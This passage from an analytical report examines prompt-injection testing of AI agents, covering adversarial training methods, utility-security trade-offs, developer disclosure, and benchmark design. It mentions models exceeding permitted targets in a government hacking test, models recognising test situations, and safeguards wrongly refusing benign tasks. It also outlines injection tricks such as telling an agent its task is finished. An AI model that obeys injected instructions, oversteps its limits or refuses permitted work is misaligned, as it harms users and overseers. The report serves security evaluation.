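|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave worse results than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. The experiment compared two trained versions of the agents, so it doesn't show that training made them easier to hijack than untrained ones. The evidence is also weak, because three of the differences are only one or two cases out of 40, and even the largest, 19 cases against 11, could be due to chance.

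The likely explanation is that the attackers kept repeating a few tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. Both attackers had incentives to vary their output, but the incentives were based on differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such variations may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

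PIPETTE instead rewards an attacker for finding a new strategy. It produced the largest collection for both models, and training on that collection gave the lowest attack success rate in every row, so size alone wasn't the problem. The attackers also differed in other ways, and He and colleagues don't claim that variety explains the whole difference. Zorz (2026) says in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a vendor advertises that its agent faced thousands of successful attacks, buyers should ask how many were really the same attack.

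Choosing a training method by attack success alone can also make an agent less useful. With RL-Hammer's attacks, supervised training made Llama more secure than reinforcement learning did, but it cut benign utility from 40.2% to 15.5%, compared with 29.9% after reinforcement learning. The full PIPETTE method, which also rewards individual steps that serve the user's task, kept benign utility at 41.2%. Attacks revised over about 250 attempts succeeded against the resulting model in at most 2.5% of the 40 cases.

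A model can also learn the attacks in a particular benchmark. In *AgentDyn*, Li and colleagues focused on older models because they thought many newer ones had trained on AgentDojo's common "important message" attack. A low success rate for that attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is secure.

### Which reports expose a bad trade

Ranking the AgentDyn results by attack success alone would put CaMeL first, although it completed no tasks. Including benign utility fixes this but leaves another gap. Hempel and colleagues use a combined score called net resilient performance, which equals benign utility × (1 − attack success rate). It gives two very different defences almost the same result:

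- PromptGuard 2: 60.0 × (1 − 0.272) = 43.7
- Prompt sandwiching: 63.3 × (1 − 0.312) = 43.6

Under attack, the agent completed 20.8% of tasks with PromptGuard 2 and 56.1% with prompt sandwiching. The combined score, like GuardedJoint, should be reported with the separate figures, including utility under attack.

The AgentDyn figures for utility under attack also appear to include runs in which the agent helped the attacker. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 55.5% of attacked tasks, and attacks succeeded in 37.8% of runs. Depending on how many runs fell into both groups, it completed between 17.7% and 55.5% of tasks safely, meaning without helping the attacker. With Kairos, the range is 35.4% to 37.1%. Kairos may therefore have increased the share of tasks completed safely, even though utility under attack was lower. Excluding runs that helped the attacker would show whether it did.

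To show whether a defence gives up too much usefulness for security, a report would therefore give benign utility, safe completion under attack and the attack success rate together. It would also give the false alarm rate on harmless tasks that contain warnings or unusual instructions, since clean tasks can fail to reveal false alarms. The test should include attack strategies that developers haven't seen, so that they gain less from training on the published attacks.

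## What developers and benchmark designers publish, and their reasons

Few companies publish even one of those figures for the agents they sell. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documents of 30 widely used agents and found that the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Most of the 30 also had no published capability scores.

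### Thirty agents on paper

The Index describes agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that can carry out a series of actions on their own and that people can use without engineering skills. Each product also had to be popular or come from a large or prominent developer. The final list has 12 chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, 5 agents that mainly operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

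For each agent, the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information from websites, documentation and published papers, but ran no tests themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% responded in some way, but only four companies made substantive comments. An entry of "none found" therefore means that the researchers found nothing public, and the company may have tested its agent without publishing the results.

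| What the developer disclosed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or another programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Capability benchmarks for computer use or coding | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model or product and what risks it found. The figure for third-party testing is unclear because Staufer and colleagues found no information on such testing for 23 agents but count it as documented for only three of the other seven. Vague disclosures may account for the remaining four. HubSpot, for example, names a company that tried to break into its Breeze agents but gives no method or results.

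Developers published no capability benchmarks for 21 of the 30 agents, so an agent without a security score often has no capability scores either. A company that publishes no scores can't be accused of showing only the flattering ones. Even so, information is missing far more often on safety than on other subjects. The Index has eight safety entries per agent, and 135 of those 240 entries (56%) are empty, compared with 92 of the remaining 1,110 (8%).

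### Who is responsible for the test

The Index covers products but not what developers publish about the underlying models. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a company that builds on Claude, for example, could point customers to Anthropic's tests. But the same model can be far easier to hijack in one harness than in another, and Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model could falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

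Often, no single company controls everything a test would need to cover. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers decide what their agents may do and which actions need approval. Those customers can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee every way they will use their agents. By contrast, OpenAI makes both the model and the harness for ChatGPT Agent, and it published a system card for that agent.

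Perplexity has published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, third-party test or benchmark score for its Comet browser. Once a user gives Comet a request, it works with little supervision. In 2025, outside researchers found several injection flaws in Comet, including one that let a malicious web page give it commands.

### Where the newest models' results appear

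Developers of leading models publish more, but they usually put capability scores in the launch announcement and security tests in a much longer system card.

OpenAI's September launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes OSWorld 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0, two of the benign benchmarks described earlier. The injection results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where they take up about two of more than 70 pages, starting on page 15. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, which announces the cheaper models, has headings for professional work, factuality, coding, computer use and alignment, but none for prompt injection or security.

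Anthropic follows a similar pattern. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software migrations, electronic devices and open problems in physics, and covers safety and alignment in a separate section further down. Readers have to go to section 5.2 of the system card for injection results, according to Mowshowitz's guide, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Developer | Where injection results appear | What a reader can compare |
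|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 models | System card | Success rates on OpenAI's own tests |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | System card, including the summary at the front | A result on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Model card | Improvement over earlier Gemini models, with no absolute rate |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Model card | An attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark |

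The Google entry comes from VentureBeat, which quotes Google's claim that Gemini 3, an older model than Gemini 4, was its "most secure model yet". The claim compares Gemini 3 only with Google's earlier models. It could be true whether attack success fell from 60% to 40% or from 2% to 1%, so a buyer can't use it to choose between Google and a competitor.

The documents also differ in how finely they break down results. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic has published separate attack success rates for four settings in which an agent might work. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on two injection tests, without separate rates for each setting or for repeated attempts. A model's security can vary widely between settings, and an average can hide that variation.

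One recent launch table does show safeguards lowering a benchmark score. Anthropic's September table lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that a footnote attributes Fable's 5.1-point deficit on Terminal-Bench to its cybersecurity safeguards. The tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity, so the safeguards were triggered in error.

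This is useful to a buyer, and a benchmark without attacks was enough to reveal it. But the safeguards exist to stop users from misusing the model, so the footnote doesn't show whether a stranger's email could hijack it. Paddo also reports from the system card that a different model takes over when the safeguards block a request, and that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on that fallback model. A single score for "Fable 5.1" would not show which model was running when an attack succeeded.

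### What a private test leaves open

OpenAI's prompt injection results show why it matters who can run a test. The October 7 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on prompt injection. 鲍's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives the section's figures. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. GPT-6 Luna resisted 99.79% and 95.80%.

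TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the equivalent results for the previous generation, from OpenAI's August 3 update. The table converts all the figures to attack success rates.

| Model | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

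Sol seems to have improved, while indirect attacks succeeded about 40% more often against the new Luna than against the old one. Either Luna became easier to hijack or OpenAI made the test harder between August and October. If the test got harder, Sol improved more than the table suggests. Only OpenAI can check, by running both generations on the same attacks.

The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models to resist injection. The scores could therefore overstate how well a model resists unfamiliar attacks, but this is an inference because the figures don't separate familiar strategies from new ones.

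In PromptArmor's FrontierBreach, an outside test, injections hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol in 33.3% of attacked runs, almost nine times OpenAI's rate of 3.77%. Both figures may be accurate, because the two tests used different tasks, attacks and probably harnesses. TechRepublic also notes that OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use. Still, a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would be misled about how much the result depends on the test.

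A developer can also run a public benchmark privately. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public competition described earlier. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. The experiment is easier to interpret than one on wholly secret tasks because it used the competition's scenarios. However, outsiders can't check how closely the internal copy matches the original or test another automated attacker under the same conditions.

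### Why developers might keep security off the front page

Developers rarely explain what they leave out of a launch table, so most accounts of their motives are inferences.

Capability scores help to sell products, and developers advertise them in their announcements. A drop in task completion under attack would weaken that message. Staufer and colleagues describe the wider pattern as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad safety principles but release the evidence selectively. There is documented evidence of the selective release but not of any intent to mislead, and the 21 agents without capability benchmarks suggest that some developers publish little about anything.

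A poor security result is also easy to quote against the company that publishes it. This is an inference too, but the misleading headline about AIRQ's ratings makes it plausible. A developer that reports a 20% attack success rate under a strong adaptive attack may look worse in the press than a competitor that reports 2% under an outdated, fixed attack. Developers that test more carefully are therefore at a disadvantage unless all developers use the same test.

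Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some tests private. Private tests let them try working attacks before they have a fix, keep those attacks out of other developers' training data, and test their own products with all safeguards in place. These reasons don't explain why a developer would leave out the number of attempts, the type of attacker or the harness, which it could describe without revealing the attacks.

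Companies that sell agent-building platforms may see security differently. Staufer and colleagues found that these companies define safety mainly through compliance and data security. They found compliance standards for 25 of the 30 agents, but internal safety results for only 5. The standards include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which concern how a company protects its systems and data, so a company can meet them and still sell an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page.

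### What a second condition costs

For designers of benign benchmarks, the most obvious objection to adding attacks is the cost of running them. AgentDojo requires 97 runs without an attack and 629 with one, so testing both conditions takes 7.5 times as many runs as testing without attacks. This cost may deter designers, but that is an inference. It has limited adversarial research, including the experiments with Security Arena and AutoPI.

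Most of AgentDojo's extra runs come from pairing every task with every attacker goal. A designer could instead attack each task once, with a randomly chosen goal. Testing with and without attacks would then take 194 runs, twice the benign total. At AgentDojo's 2024 prices for GPT-4o, the full test cost about $39, and the smaller version would have cost about $9.

The smaller test would be less precise, but by less than the number of runs suggests, because attacks on the same task tend to have similar results. If a benchmark has n tasks and m attacked runs per task, the margin of error for an attack success rate p is approximately:

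margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)r)/m )

Here r measures how closely results on the same task agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). AgentDojo has 97 tasks and about 6.5 attacked runs per task. With an attack success rate of 50%, the margins are:

| Agreement between attacks on the same task (r) | One attack per task (97 runs) | Every pairing (629 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±10 points | ±4 points |
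| 0.5 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
| 1 | ±10 points | ±10 points |

If r is 0.5, which is only an assumption, the 532 additional runs reduce the margin from 10 points to about 8. The full set also shows which attacker goals work on which tasks. A leaderboard that mainly needs an overall rate could do without this detail and spend the money on more tasks.

Doubling the runs costs more on newer benchmarks with long tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, and adaptive attacks cost far more still. Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave out a small, fixed set of attacks, but a much better reason to leave out adaptive attacks or run them only on the leading entrants.

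Building the attacks also takes work. A designer must decide what each attacker controls, place the attack text where the agent will read it, and write a check for whether the attacker's goal was met. Software such as DoomArena reduces this work, but the designer still has to choose a believable attacker for each environment. For command-line tests, that could be someone who poisons a software project, as in the cases described earlier, because these tests usually contain files that an outsider could have written.

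### Repeatable tests and ageing attacks

Leaderboards need results that other people can reproduce, and adaptive attacks make this difficult. In Security Arena, for example, identical batches produced uneven results. Benchmark designers may leave out attackers for this reason, but this is only an inference. Fixed attacks are much easier to repeat, so the need for reproducible results can't justify having no attacks at all.

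The results of a fixed test can mean different things for successive models. 鲍 reports OpenAI's warning that its more intelligent models increasingly recognise test situations and sometimes mistake the obstacles in a test for prompt injections. The warning was about tests of whether models respect restrictions, but the same confusion could affect a benign benchmark if an agent refuses a legitimate instruction because it resembles an attack.

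The designers' best documented difficulty is that benchmarks age. Even the Arena's planned quarterly updates may lag behind the models, because OpenAI alone published three system cards this autumn, on September 3, October 7 and November 17, the last being the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Several generations of a model could face the same attacks between updates, which helps comparisons over time but gives developers longer to train against those attacks.

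### Publishing attacks that work

A benchmark is easiest to check when its designers publish everything, but published attacks can help criminals. In the Arena, the attacks that beat the most robust model often worked on the others too, so publishing them could have exposed users of many products.

Under a documented policy, the organisers share most of the attacks only with developers and government institutes, probably to avoid helping people attack commercial products.

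The drawback is that developers can practise on attacks that independent researchers can't examine. If a developer's score improves, outsiders can't tell whether the model resists injection better in general or has only learned to resist the attacks in that collection. As one solution, the people who run the test could give developers only part of the collection and keep the rest for scoring. They could also publish older attacks once those no longer work on current products.

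AgentDojo's attacks have always been public, and its results have remained useful for some purposes. Anyone can rerun the attacks, which is how later researchers found that the benchmark's measures overlap and that an attack's location matters. Benchmark designers could combine the two approaches by publishing a small set of attacks and keeping a second set private. If the two sets were equally difficult at the start, a large gap between an agent's scores on them would suggest that it had learned the public one.

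### Developers that publish anyway

Developers have been more open about flaws than we would expect if they simply hid bad results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped with the Arena, a public test of their own models. The developers of 18 of the 30 agents in the Index accept outside reports of flaws, and many pay for them.

Some developers also report their position on a test they don't control. Anthropic states in the opening summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. It also reports the less flattering result that the model was broadly comparable to two earlier Claude models on agent safety. The summary for Claude Opus 5 again lists injection among the tests of agent safety, so a buyer who reads only the first few pages would at least learn that Anthropic had tested for it.

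Anthropic had an obvious reason to mention Gray Swan's benchmark, where its model ranked first. Developers whose models do badly have less reason to quote results from a shared benchmark, and readers can easily fail to notice the omission. xAI is a partial counterexample because it published Grok 4.20's AgentDojo result, which was much worse than the previous model's.

OpenAI has also compared how well models resist jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its rules, at several attack budgets over long conversations. This is more useful than a single rate. According to 鲍, GPT-6 Sol and Luna did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested. OpenAI could report indirect injection the same way, so that buyers could use the result for the budget closest to a real attacker's.

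### Governments, standards and buyers

Government institutes test leading models before and after release, but much of this testing concerns risks other than attacks on the agent. OpenAI describes a routine test that the UK AI Security Institute began on July 25, in which models had to break into three connected simulated networks. On August 3, the institute told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted targets. Of the 19 events it identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. The test measured hacking skill, and the violations were an incidental finding. It didn't measure whether a malicious document could take control of the agent.

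Similarly, the contents list of the GPT-6 Astra card names the institute under alignment and under monitoring of the model's reasoning, but names no outside tester under prompt injection. The institute does work on injection elsewhere, and helped to sponsor the Arena and create the b³ benchmark.

In the United States, the NIST hijacking tests described earlier came from the group now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST isn't a regulator, so its tests and advice don't require developers to publish an attack success rate, but they can influence what buyers ask for.

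Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to carry out adversarial testing and document it. It doesn't prescribe a prompt injection benchmark or require developers to publish their scores. The duty also falls on the model's developer, but whether an attacker can hijack an agent often depends on the harness another company has built around the model.

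Companies adopt voluntary technical standards when they have a practical reason to. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Supporting it makes a product work with more software. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests under RFC 9421, an internet standard that lets a website verify where a request came from. Websites get most of the benefit from signing, which may explain the low uptake. A standard for reporting attack results could have the same problem, because buyers would benefit while the burden fell on developers. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

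Buyers may have more influence than they have used. Business software companies advertise compliance certificates at least partly because customers ask for them, although the Index doesn't test this explanation. A large customer could likewise make a paired test a condition of purchase and specify its own tools, its likely attackers and the harness it will use. The contract would bind that supplier even if no law required the test.
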